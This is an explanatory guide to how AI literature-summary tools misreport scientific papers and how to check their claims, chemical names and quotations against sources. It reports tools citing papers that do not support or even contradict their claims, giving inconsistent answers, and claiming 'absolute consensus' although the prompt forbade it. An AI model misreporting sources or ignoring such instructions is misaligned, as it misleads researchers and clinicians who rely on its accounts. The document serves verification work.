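# How AI literature-summary tools misreport papers, and how to check their chemical names, findings and quotations

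## What these tools do and how they can misreport a paper

Literature-summary tools find scientific papers and use a language model to summarise them or extract data from them. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, after training on a very large amount of text. Students, researchers and doctors type in a question and get back a few paragraphs with citations within seconds or minutes. Examples include Consensus, Elicit, SciSpace, Scite, Undermind, OpenEvidence and Ai2 Scholar QA, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI. Some tools also show a supporting quotation, which is a passage from the paper offered as evidence for a statement.

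The summary can still misreport the papers behind it. In the following example, both the trial and the tool's answer are invented. The abstract describes a double-blind trial in 60 adults, in which neither the participants nor the staff knew who was taking the real substance. Creatine ethyl ester, a chemical derivative of the supplement creatine, did not improve recall versus placebo, but reaction time fell by 12 ms. The tool reports that creatine improved recall, cut reaction time by 12 ms and raised sleep quality by 15% in a double-blind trial of 60 adults. As evidence, it quotes "did not improve recall versus placebo".

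The design, the number of participants and the 12 ms in this answer all match the abstract, which makes the rest easier to believe. But the answer confuses creatine with creatine ethyl ester, reverses the result on recall, and makes a claim about sleep, which the abstract doesn't mention. The quotation is word for word from the abstract, but it contradicts the sentence it should support. A checker splits such an answer into single claims and labels each one, because one overall verdict would hide these differences.

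### From a question to a cited answer

Most companies publish little about how their products work. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025) described theirs in full in *Ai2 Scholar QA*, and the other public designs are broadly similar. They use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program first retrieves text from a collection of papers, then has a language model write an answer from that text.

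These tools first search for relevant papers. In Scholar QA, a language model rewrites the user's question into search queries, which the program runs against an index of more than 100 million abstracts and another of 11.7 million full papers, cut into passages of at most 480 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The search returns up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts. It can miss the best paper, but how much of each paper the tool has matters more to someone checking a summary. In *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, a librarian's review of that product, Tay (2025) found that Consensus uses only the title and abstract for most papers behind a paywall. If the abstract leaves out the dose, or which form of a compound the participants took, the language model never receives that detail and may make up a plausible one.

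Next, the tool narrows the results. A second model scores each passage against the question, and Scholar QA keeps the 50 with the highest scores. Consensus starts with about 1,500 candidates and, in its middle "Pro" mode, cuts them to 20 papers, based partly on citation counts, recency and journal reputation. In Scholar QA, a language model then copies the sentences relevant to the question from each paper's abstract and remaining passages, joining them with ellipses.

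Cutting papers up like this separates sentences from their context. For example, if a paper compares two forms of creatine and names each one only at the start of its own paragraph, a passage that begins later in the paragraph will contain the result but not the name. Scholar QA reduces this risk by overlapping its passages by a sentence and adding the abstract, but doesn't remove it. The ellipses can also mislead readers, because the two halves of a joined quotation may come from different experiments.

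The model then drafts an outline, assigns the copied quotations to its sections, and writes the sections one after another. The worst errors in the creatine answer could all arise at this stage, even if the model had been given the right sentence. One Scholar QA user complained that an answer referred to rats when the cited paper was about rabbits getting cholesterol from their diet. When Singh and colleagues sorted 383 neutral or negative comments from users, "incorrect or missing reference" was the second most common category, after requests for more detail.

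Some of the text may not be based on any paper. If no quotation fits a section of the outline, Scholar QA's model writes that section from what it learned in training, and the tool marks it "LLM Memory". This was a deliberate choice, because an earlier version had to keep to the quotations, and when the search found little of use, it discussed them without answering the question. Background knowledge also mattered for more than 30% of the test questions. Readers can at least tell from the label that there is no source to check the section against. A sentence from memory is much harder to spot when it is unmarked and next to a citation.

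Some systems revise their drafts. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes one that draws on 45 million papers; its model writes a first answer, criticises it, searches again and rewrites it. Revision can fix mistakes, but it can also introduce them. In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025), Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues interviewed eight researchers about their use of language models for literature reviews, and heard that citations often became attached to unrelated ideas when a model rewrote the text. These researchers mostly used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so their experience may not apply to a tool that links each citation to a stored passage.

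Last, the tool has to attach the citation or quotation. Some systems write the answer first and look for support afterwards. Others, including Scholar QA, have the model cite as it writes. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found that a model using the second method can still cite a document that doesn't support its answer. They tested Command R+, which the company Cohere built for cited answers, on questions that Wikipedia can answer. From each answer they took a short phrase that had carried a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document where it proved nothing, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when it was one the model had judged relevant but had not cited before.

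So a few matching words were often enough to produce a citation. The test covered only one model, now two years old, and pasting in phrases is an artificial test. Still, it suggests how a quotation like the one in the creatine example could be cited for a claim it contradicts. "Did not improve recall versus placebo" shares its key words with the claim that creatine improved recall.

### Faithful and factual

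Readers can judge a summary by whether it is faithful and whether it is factual. A statement is faithful if it contains only what is in its source, the abstract or full paper the tool worked from, even if that source is wrong. It is factual if it is true, whether or not the source supports it.

An AI tool can make a correct statement but cite a paper that doesn't support it. Jeong (2026) reports an example in *OpenBioRQ*, a set of unsolved biomedical questions for testing AI systems. A model wrote that the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine "remained ∼91%" against symptomatic COVID-19. This is roughly correct, and the model named the right trial, but the identifier it gave leads to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

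A summary can also be faithful to a paper and still be false. If the researchers in the creatine trial had measured a 21 ms fall in reaction time but misprinted it as 12 ms in the abstract, a tool that reported 12 ms for creatine ethyl ester would be repeating the paper's error.

Comparing an answer with its source tests only whether the answer is faithful to the source, not whether it is true. This limits the check but also makes it manageable, because the checker doesn't need to know whether creatine ethyl ester really affects memory. Faithfulness and truth do need separate verdicts. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, has a model judge whether the cited source supports a claim and, separately, whether the claim is true. For the first verdict, the model may use only the sources that the report cited, so other evidence for the claim can't make up for a citation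 that doesn't support it.

The vocabulary varies between papers. Wallat and colleagues use "correctness" for the match between a statement and its cited document. They call a citation faithful only if the document also caused the model to make the statement. A checker who sees only the finished text can test correctness but not faithfulness.

### Invented references and misreported papers

The best-known failure of language models in science is citing papers that do not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Some real references always fail a database search because the title is garbled or the source is obscure, so they took the failure rate from before language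 models became widespread as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. The figure is therefore a statistical estimate, not a count of individually identified fakes. Their data ran to August 2025, and they assumed that the trend continued to the end of the year.

A second audit, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, also found a steep rise in the proportion of papers citing a non-existent work. It went from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

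Literature-summary tools seem to contribute little to the problem of made-up references. Chatbots that answer without searching can write references from memory, but a tool that has retrieved real papers can check its citations against them. In the method Tay described in 2026, the program gives every retrieved paper a tag, and the model puts the tags into its draft. Ordinary code, which unlike a language model behaves the same way every time, then confirms that each tag belongs to a paper the search returned. If one does not, the model has to try again.

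The available tests are small, but they fit this account. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers looked up the references that five systems gave in answers about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. They verified all 47 references from OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature, but classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. Tay ran 100 references from Consensus and Undermind through an automatic verifier, which flagged seven as suspicious. All seven were real works with faulty records, such as a missing identifier or an altered title.

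The tag check does not test whether the sentence beside the tag is right. In the creatine example every tag would pass, because the paper exists and the search found it. Jeong tested agents, which are models that run their own searches, on open biomedical questions. Of the 4,863 citations the agents produced, only 0.7% led to no real record. A language model judged that 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that does not support the claim, and a second model from a different developer put that share at 10.6%. Jeong left the comparison with human experts for later, so the exact rate is uncertain, but on either figure unsupporting papers far outnumber invented ones.

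Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) similarly argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main danger in AI-written research reports is shifting from isolated factual errors to weak or misleading links between claims and evidence. Misreporting of real papers, the subject here, also takes more work to detect than invented references, because a database search can expose an invented reference in seconds, while someone has to open a real paper to check whether it was reported correctly.

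### The promise that every paper is real

Consensus advertises its protection against invented references: "Every paper we cite is guaranteed to be real." The company divides hallucinations (plausible but false output from a model) into fake sources, wrong facts from the model's memory, and misread sources, and says that only misread sources can occur in its tool. The TMC Library at the Texas Medical Center reproduces this explanation for its users. Elicit is more cautious, promising on its help page only to reduce hallucinations.

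The promise is narrow, but people can overstate it when they repeat it. The University of Virginia Library's *To avoid AI hallucinations, try Consensus* says that the product cannot "cite wrong facts", and that it could still summarise real sources incorrectly but has safeguards that minimise the risk. One reason it gives is that the language model was trained only on academic papers. That is hard to reconcile with Tay's review, which reported in 2025 that the Pro and Deep modes run on GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

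Jonathan Jarry tested Consensus in September 2025 for McGill University's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, mostly in its free Quick mode, which summarises the abstracts of up to ten papers. He asked about a disease that does not exist, "venous vitreous adenoma", and Consensus found no papers on it. He then entered two of the fake citations from a US government health report, and it again found nothing and made nothing up. Jarry caught no invented citations among the hundreds it returned, though he did not check them all.

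The answers were less dependable. Asked about a second imaginary disease, a "rectal meningioma" (meningiomas grow in the membranes around the brain), Consensus called the research "limited" because the condition is "extremely rare". Jarry entered the same question about acetaminophen in pregnancy three times. Two answers raised concerns about the child's brain development without mentioning that the mother's illness, rather than the drug, might explain the link. The third included that caveat. When the question was whether ivermectin can treat cancer, a coloured bar that tallies the papers for and against leaned towards yes, while the text beside it described the evidence in humans as insufficient.

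The sharpest contradiction came when Amy Bergeron, a medical librarian at the Université de Montréal, asked Consensus about two ways of rebuilding the mouth after cancer surgery. In Quick mode, it answered that pedicled flaps (tissue that stays attached to its own blood supply) lead to more complications than free flaps, but in Pro mode it answered that they lead to fewer. When Jarry repeated the question later, both modes answered that pedicled flaps lead to fewer complications.

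The product has probably changed since. McGill University's test does not measure how often it misreports papers, because Jarry did not compare the answers with the cited papers sentence by sentence. Bergeron's two answers cannot both be factual as general statements, but both could be faithful to their sources if they drew on different papers, or if one came from abstracts and the other from full texts. Nobody can tell whether either happened without knowing exactly what text the tool had for each answer.

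## Choosing the source, splitting the answer into claims and labelling them

Two careful people can count different numbers of errors in the same answer if they compare it with different texts, split it into different claims or define "supported" differently. A checker therefore has to settle all three before checking the first claim.

### Abstract or full text

An abstract leaves out most of a paper, so a claim missing from it may still be in the results section. Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, found many such cases in dictyBase, a database on the social amoeba *Dictyostelium*. Its expert curators write short statements about genes and cite a paper for each. According to one statement, messenger RNA from the gene *pkaC* starts at a low level and peaks 20 hours into development. The cited paper's abstract describes the study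 only broadly and doesn't mention this pattern. Someone with only the abstract would have to label the statement "not stated", although the full paper is the curator's evidence for it.

Across 1,857 pairs of a statement and a cited paper, the abstract supported the detailed statement in 44%, supported only its core in 35%, and was insufficient in 21%. These shares are approximate because a language model helped assign the labels. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier dataset with human labels, in which 63% of the abstracts cited for a claim contained evidence for or against it.

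The checker should judge a tool against the text that the tool had. Suppose the full creatine paper did report a 15% rise in sleep quality, in a table that the abstract leaves out. A tool with only the abstract couldn't have taken the figure from that table, so its claim about sleep is "not stated". A checker who used the full paper would credit the tool for a guess that happened to be right. If the tool had the full paper and the checker looks only at the abstract, correct details will look invented.

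Some products don't disclose which text they used. If a supporting quotation appears in the body of the paper but not in the abstract, the tool had more than the abstract. If the source is still unclear, the checker can label the claim against both the abstract and the full paper and report both results.

Someone who wants to cite the paper needs the full text, even if the tool used only the abstract, because abstracts can misreport their papers. *Less is More* (2026) lists studies that found missing information, inconsistent numbers, incomplete reporting of harms, and conclusions stronger than the evidence in abstracts.

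Reading every paper in full is slow, so the program in *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) starts with the abstract and opens the full text only if the abstract doesn't settle the claim. The abstract was enough for 67% of claims. The program scored 86.7 out of 100, 4.5 points better than the best method that used abstracts alone, but the test had only 91 claims, so the gain amounts to about four of them. The program can also miss errors, because it never opens the full text when the abstract seems to support the claim, even if the results section undercuts it.

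Using the full paper instead of the abstract helps only if the checker finds the relevant passages. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, compared several ways of giving evidence to programs that classify citations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the programs averaged 0.444 with the abstract and 0.551 with the best method of selecting sentences from the full paper. Three other selection methods scored between 0.425 and 0.439, no better than the abstract.

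### Sentences or single claims

Checking whole sentences is quick and keeps each statement in context, but a sentence often contains both correct and incorrect information. If the creatine answer were written as one sentence, a strict checker would reject the correct parts along with the errors, while a lenient one might see the matching 12 ms and pass it all. Automated checkers can also be too lenient. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that accepted compound statements when the evidence supported only part of them.

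In 2020, Wadden and colleagues required each claim to cover a single point. A sentence that gave both how far virus droplets travel and how long they stay in the air had to be split into two claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to the evaluation of AI-written text. The researchers had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people, then split the text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts.

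A language model first split each biography into facts, and people corrected the split. Other people then compared the facts with Wikipedia, and the score was the share of facts that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71%. The work cost about $4 per biography.

This score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't conflict with itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies but less well for scientific papers, where an abstract can disagree with the results section and a wrong dose usually matters more than a wrong publication year. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that all facts matter equally, and weights each claim in an answer to a veterinary question by the harm it could do if it were wrong.

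Much of the other work since 2023 has tried to restore the context that splitting removes. Of two methods from 2024, SAFE replaces pronouns with names, and VeriScore keeps times and places inside the claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example of a sentence that gives France's population in 2026 without its overseas departments. The claim that France has 64.5 million people leaves out the date and the exclusion, but if the claim includes them, one wrong year makes all of it wrong. TriQua therefore stores the core statement and each qualifier separately, so that a checker can mark only the year as wrong. With the main model in the test, its scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore, which is a small improvement.

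Many scientific claims can't be understood without context. In *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) had annotators record whether they could understand claims from papers without reading the surrounding text. They could in 1,088 of 1,633 examples. They needed the preceding sentences in another 330 and the full paper in the remaining 215.

Splitting can also go wrong. When Kartáč and colleagues inspected 120 passages that a language model had split, they found problems in 11. Five splits slightly changed the meaning, three left claims joined, two left it unclear what a word such as "it" referred to, and one produced an uninformative claim. The model hadn't invented or dropped any claims. Other systems may do worse. *CREDENCE* (2026) warns that splitting can drop the names of things, which would be a serious problem when checking chemical names.

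Each claim also needs its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) divided 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had a language model judge the rumours. Splitting helped when each claim came with its own passage of evidence. When the researchers repeated all the evidence after every claim, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. A person checking by hand can copy the relevant sentence from the paper next to each claim.

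A workable rule is to split the answer wherever one part could be right and another wrong, and to keep in each part the details it needs to make sense, such as the dose, comparison group or date.

### Three labels, and whether to add "partly"

A claim is supported if the source contains it or it follows directly from what the source contains. It is contradicted if it and the source cannot both be right. Otherwise it is not stated. A source doesn't contradict a claim by leaving it out, so the sleep claim is "not stated", however implausible it seems.

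Wadden and colleagues applied such labels to scientific abstracts in an early dataset called SciFact. Annotators wrote claims from sentences that cited a paper, without seeing that paper's abstract. Other annotators then labelled each abstract as supporting the claim, refuting it or giving too little information. For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences that justified their choice. The researchers preferred abstracts partly because annotators in earlier projects had often disagreed when working with full documents.

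*Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset closest to these tools, which comes from the publisher Elsevier. The team took claims from answers by Scopus AI, Elsevier's research assistant, and compared them with up to 20 abstracts per answer. Their experts followed a decision tree. They first asked whether the abstracts allowed any verdict, then whether a passage supported the claim and none contradicted it. If not, they looked for a wrong name, a wrong number or a reversed meaning, and then for missing conditions and faulty reasoning.

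Two other recent datasets take their claims from papers instead of from a tool's answers. A study by He and colleagues used the full text to check how information science papers cite other papers. *FactReview* (2026) collected papers' claims about their own work. A program proposed the claims, and annotators corrected and labelled them.

| Dataset | Size | Labelling | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
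| SciFact, Wadden and colleagues | 1,409 claims | Scientists and students; 232 pairs labelled twice | Kappa 0.75 |
| SciHal25, Li and colleagues | 4,592 claims | One expert; two more if the first disagreed with a language model | 55%, kappa 0.30, on the harder half |
| He and colleagues | 1,444 citations | Three experts, after several pilot rounds | Kappa 0.75 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | 4,986 claims | Three veterinary experts or students per claim; supported, yes or no | Alpha 0.62 |
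| *FactReview* | 7,300 claims in 60 papers | A third annotator settled disagreements | 82.6% |

Kappa and alpha measure agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The low figure for SciHal25 covers only claims on which the first expert and a language model had already disagreed, so it understates agreement on the whole set. Even so, the disagreements weren't all borderline, since for 485 of these 2,466 claims one expert chose "entailment" (supported) and the other "contradiction". Non-expert labellers at Elicit also agreed poorly, as the section on automated checkers explains. Labelling is also slow. The experts needed about seven minutes per claim, so the five claims in the creatine answer would take about 35 minutes.

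Many of the errors in such datasets are artificial. An expert wrote the refuted claims in SciFact by negating supported ones, and Li and colleagues had a language model plant errors in 65% of their claims. Ho and colleagues altered the papers' tables and figures instead of the claims, so that a claim's label couldn't be guessed from its wording. The share of contradicted claims in these datasets therefore doesn't show how often real tools contradict their sources.

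The case for a fourth label, "partly supported", is stronger for single claims that go too far than for sentences that mix supported and unsupported claims. Min and colleagues rejected the label because people draw the line in different places, and because most mixed sentences can be split into claims that are each either supported or not. But splitting doesn't help if the abstract reports faster reactions in 60 adults and the tool claims faster reactions in everyone, because that claim has no separate false part.

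He and colleagues reserved the label "partially supported" for such cases. At least one part of the claim must have clear support, and the claim must go beyond that support in scope or strength. They counted this as a minor error. Their annotators agreed about as well with six detailed labels as with three broad ones, so a fourth label can work if its definition is this narrow. Li and colleagues classed overclaiming as contradiction, so the same overgeneralisation would get different labels in the two datasets.

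With only three labels, the checker labels an overgeneralisation "not stated" unless the source rules it out, and can record the type of error in a note.

### The creatine answer as five claims

The hypothetical tool from the first section had only the abstract, so the abstract is the source. The table labels each claim in the tool's answer.

| Claim in the answer | What the abstract contains | Label |
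|---|---|---|
| The trial was double-blind, in 60 adults | The same design and number | Supported |
| The substance was creatine | Creatine ethyl ester | Contradicted (substance error) |
| The substance improved recall | No improvement versus placebo | Contradicted |
| The substance cut reaction time by 12 ms | A fall of 12 ms | Supported |
| The substance raised sleep quality by 15% | Nothing about sleep | Not stated |

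Two of the five claims are supported, but that count depends on how the claims are worded. The last three refer to "the substance", so the wrong name counts as one error. If each of them named creatine, the claim about reaction time would also be unsupported, leaving only one supported. Counting the name once shows more clearly what went wrong, but the checker should add a note that the 12 ms figure is for creatine ethyl ester. Otherwise a reader could take the "supported" label as evidence about creatine.

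The first claim could also be split into two, one for the design and one for the number of participants, which would make three of six claims supported. Anyone comparing tools has to apply the same splitting rule to all of them. The choice of denominator comes up again when the labels are used to calculate an error rate.

### Two errors in one sentence

Suppose the tool had written only "Creatine improved recall." This sentence is hard to label as a whole. The abstract has no result for creatine, which suggests "not stated", but its result on recall is in the opposite direction, which suggests "contradicted". Splitting the sentence lets you label the substance and the direction of the result separately.

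The checker can look for a second error by correcting the first and rereading the sentence. The corrected version, "Creatine ethyl ester improved recall", has the right compound but still conflicts with the abstract.

Sometimes a sentence can have only one label, for example when a checker is scoring whole sentences. He et al. ranked their labels by seriousness and used the most serious one that applied, placing papers unrelated to the claim above contradictions. With three labels, a simpler order is "contradicted", then "not stated", then "supported". "Creatine raised sleep quality by 15%" would then be labelled "contradicted" because it names the wrong substance, although the abstract doesn't mention sleep. A single label hides the other error, so the checker's notes should list both.

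## Checking that a quotation is really in the paper

A supporting quotation is the easiest part of an answer to check, because a program can search for the words of hundreds of quotations without anyone needing to understand the chemistry. But the search only shows whether the words are in the paper, so it would not catch the misleading quotation in the creatine answer.

An ordinary text search misses many genuine quotations. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS*, tried to find 18,580 quotations in 1,020 chemistry papers. The standard search in PyMuPDF, a software library for reading PDF files, found 43.6% of them. Their program, which first evened out differences in hyphens, symbols and spacing, then allowed for small gaps, found 92.6%, or about 9,000 more quotations. Six people who looked at the results judged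 91.9% of the quotations to be highlighted exactly right.

### The search, step by step

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues checked 302 quotations with a script. The procedure below follows theirs and adds a step for quotations that don't match exactly.

1. Extract the text of the PDF page by page, in several modes.
2. Normalise the quotation and the extracted text in the same way, so that differences in hyphenation, spacing, line numbers and special characters disappear. Keep the original text as well.
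3. Search the page that the tool named.
4. If the quotation isn't there, search the whole document.
5. If the full quotation matches in any mode, report it as exact, and note whether the page was right.
6. If it doesn't, look for the closest passage. Report the quotation as altered if most of its words appear there in the same order, and as absent if nothing comes close.

Checking a quotation requires extracting the text in several modes, because a PDF stores characters and their positions, not always in reading order. The manual for Debian's *pdftotext*, a free extraction program, lists three modes. The default undoes columns and hyphenation and puts the text in reading order, "layout" keeps the arrangement on the page, and "raw" keeps the order in which the file stores the text. The manual no longer recommends "raw", but a sentence that one mode breaks up may be intact in another.

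In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models to answer medical questions with word-for-word quotations from clinical guidelines. To normalise the text, their program converts everything to lower case, treats all dashes alike and all quotation marks alike, reduces each run of spaces to one, and removes the guideline's reference markers. Only 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched character for character, but another 23.9% matched after normalising. With all the rules applied, the share of quotations that matched ranged from 66.2% for GPT-4.1 mini to 100% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, though quotations fully supported the claims far less often than they matched the guidelines.

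Normalising can also erase differences that matter, especially in chemistry. In lower case, Co (cobalt) and CO (carbon monoxide) look the same. A program that deletes every hyphen may also delete minus signs, so that a change of −12 ms matches one of 12 ms. Liu and colleagues rejoin a word split at the end of a line only if the pieces form a word, which leaves names such as "ZSM-5", a catalyst, intact. If a quotation contains a formula or a negative number, a person should compare it with the original text.

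### Near matches

The last step needs a rule for what counts as a close match. Liu and colleagues compare the quotation with stretches of text between 70% and 130% of its length. For each stretch, their program finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides that series's word count by the length of the longer of the two texts. It accepts a score of 0.8 or more.

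This rule is good at finding the right passage but unsafe as a test of wording. Suppose the creatine abstract says "did not improve recall versus placebo" and a tool quotes it as "did improve recall versus placebo". All five quoted words appear in order in the original six, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83, and the reversed quotation passes. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system for judging how new a paper's ideas are, with an even looser rule that accepts quotations with a confidence score above 0.6. A near match should therefore count as altered until someone has checked which words changed.

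Vilca-Solorzano, Yana-Yucra and colleagues (2026), in *CITAE*, ran into a related problem with their free research assistant, which hides any quotation it can't find in the document. The first version accepted a quotation if its first eight words were in the source, so a quotation with a real opening and an invented ending could pass. The new version requires a match for either the full quotation or an unbroken run of words from its start that makes up at least 80% of it. In a test of 50 quotations, it kept all 20 genuine ones and rejected the other 30, including six with invented endings. The test was small, and the invented endings must have been fairly long, because a ten-word quotation with only its last word wrong will usually still pass. That one word could be "children" where the paper has "adults".

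When a quotation contains an ellipsis, Zhang and colleagues split it there and require the pieces to appear in the source in the same order, ignoring pieces shorter than ten characters. A quotation can pass this test and still be false. If the abstract contained the sentence "Creatine ethyl ester did not improve recall versus placebo", a tool could quote it as "Creatine ethyl ester did … improve recall versus placebo" and pass, so the checker also has to read the words that the tool left out.

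Someone checking a few quotations by hand can search the PDF for a short, distinctive phrase without hyphens or formulas, then read the whole sentence. Short phrases work better because long ones are more likely to contain a line break or a reference number. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the ordinary search did best with quotations of 41 to 80 characters and got worse as the quotations grew longer.

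### Why a genuine quotation can seem to be missing

Scanned papers cause the most trouble because each page is a picture, so a program has to recognise the letters first. *RaV-IDP* (2026) reports an average character error rate of 0.517 on 100 scanned forms and 0.048 on 25 ordinary PDFs of scientific papers. A clean scan of a journal article is probably easier to read than those forms, but even a few wrong letters can prevent an exact match with the quotation.

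A page that looks normal on screen can also produce gibberish when its text is extracted. PyMuPDF's *FAQ* explains that some files lack the information that links the shapes in a font to letters, and that some publishers scramble the text to prevent copying. The remedy in both cases is to treat the page as a scan, which the FAQ also suggests for pages that yield fewer than ten characters. If the text is still unreadable, the quotation should be marked "could not check" rather than "absent".

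Smaller differences are easier to fix. Many fonts print "fi" or "ffi" as one joined character, called a ligature. The PyMuPDF library keeps ligatures by default, according to its *Constants and Enumerations* page, so a search for "efficacy" can fail even when the word is visible on the page. The program in *Lightweight and Production-Ready PDF Visual Element Parsing* (2026) replaces ligatures with ordinary letters and invisible spaces with normal ones.

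Columns and chemical formulas make quotations harder to match. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) warns that text recognition can mix lines from neighbouring columns, which would break up almost any quotation longer than a line. *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026) tested an improved version of GROBID, a program that extracts text from scientific papers. Most of the remaining errors were in hyphenation and in the spaces around formulas, units and symbols. Removing all spaces from the quotation and the extracted text before comparing them keeps the spacing errors from affecting the match.

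Page numbers also cause false alarms. The fifteenth page of a PDF may have 751 printed on it, and a tool may give either number. According to the PDF Association, a file can contain page labels, which let a PDF viewer display the printed numbers, but not every file has them. Springer Nature says on its help page that PDFs of papers published online ahead of print have temporary page numbers, which start at 1 and are unrelated to the final ones. A checker should try every numbering that could apply, and record a wrong page separately from wrong wording.

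The tool may also have used another version of the paper, such as a preprint, so the checker should search other versions before concluding that a missing quotation was invented.

Even an exact match shows only that the words are somewhere in the file. They may come from the reference list or from a passage about someone else's study. Matching a very short quotation proves almost nothing, since a phrase like "versus placebo" would appear in thousands of papers.

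### Quotations from 102 papers on one weather pattern

Al Kalbani and colleagues used the procedure in the most complete test of quotations from whole papers so far. Their subject was the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz, a team member, had already led a published review of all the articles containing the phrase that his group could find, 102 in total. The review classed 18 as discussing the plume in substance and 84 as mentioning it only in passing.

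The researchers first asked five AI tools to find the articles. The best found 42, and all five together found 57. Lack of journal access explained much of the shortfall. When the researchers signed in through their university library, the coding assistant Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. Every article the five tools named was real. The researchers threw out a sixth search, by Google's NotebookLM, because it had used the published review's data. That search named an article that doesn't exist.

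For the second test, the researchers gave the PDFs of all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, with no access to the web or the published review. Each tool had to fill in a table with one row per article and 17 fixed columns, including how the article used the term, which hazards it described, and a supporting quotation with its page number. The script then searched the PDFs for every quotation.

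| | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations given | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Word for word | 100 | 101 | 94 |
| Altered | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| On the page given | 100 | 98 | 42 of the 94 exact ones |
| Passing mentions classed as substantial | 66 of 84 (79%) | 34 of 84 (40%) | 65 of 84 (77%) |

None of the 302 quotations was made up. The seven altered ones came from the right articles, but NotebookLM had dropped or changed words without marking where. For the two articles without a quotation, Codex noted that the main text didn't mention the plume, and in one of them the phrase appeared only in the reference list.

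NotebookLM's page numbers were much less accurate than its wording. The prompt asked for PDF page numbers, but the tool mixed them with printed ones, and 52 of its 94 exact quotations were on neither the PDF page nor the printed page with the number it gave. If the script had searched only the cited page, it would have reported more than half of these quotations as missing.

The tools did less well when they wrote prose. In the third test, each wrote a review of the same articles on ten set themes, with a source and page for every claim. Codex used no direct quotations. Claude Code used many, and a reviewer who checked only those in two of the ten themes found them all accurate. NotebookLM used two and cited both incorrectly. It credited one to a 2024 article on windstorms in France, but the sentence is from a referee's comment on the manuscript, and the article has no page with the number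 given. The other was real but had the wrong page number. Just outside its quotation marks, NotebookLM had changed the original's "mechanism" to "mechanics", which made the sentence nonsense. A script that checks only the text between quotation marks would miss this change.

### Exact quotations beside wrong judgements

An exact quotation is little evidence that the rest of an answer is right, as the last row of the table shows. All three tools recognised the 18 articles that discuss the plume in substance, but they also put many of the passing mentions in that class. Agreement with the published review, measured by kappa, was 0.09 for Codex and NotebookLM, hardly better than chance, and 0.34 for Claude Code. Codex quoted perfectly but misjudged four in five passing mentions, often in the same row as an exact quotation. Someone relying on Codex's table would greatly overestimate how much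 research has been done on the Spanish plume.

Other columns had errors too. The published review recorded a prefrontal trough, a line of low pressure ahead of a cold front, in seven articles. NotebookLM found six of these but also reported a trough in 33 articles where the review had none. Codex reported no false troughs but found only one of the seven.

Two experts scored the written reviews without knowing which tool had produced each one. Both gave every tool higher marks for accuracy than for insight. All three tools overstated how far researchers in the field agree, and one claimed "absolute consensus", although the prompt had forbidden such claims without evidence. For future research, Codex and Claude Code proposed topics close to those in the published review, while NotebookLM repeated gaps already identified in the articles.

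The experts also found errors that no quotation check would catch. One tool said that a warm conveyor belt, a current of warm air, brings cooler air. Another shortened "capping inversion" to CIN, which stands for "convective inhibition". In the third case, a tool repeated an error from several of the articles by calling the plume a warm, moist layer. The original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer, so the tool's description was faithful to those articles but not factual.

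The study covered one topic in one field, and each tool did each task once, with one prompt. NotebookLM's seven altered quotations could partly reflect an unlucky run, and the later section on error rates explains how uncertain such counts are. The researchers scored only four of the 17 columns against the published review, and counted any mistake in that review as a mistake by the tool. One of the two experts had led the review, and the two gave the same score only 24% of the time. The tools were all general-purpose products, in their July and August 2026 versions, so specialised ones such as Consensus or Elicit might do better or worse.

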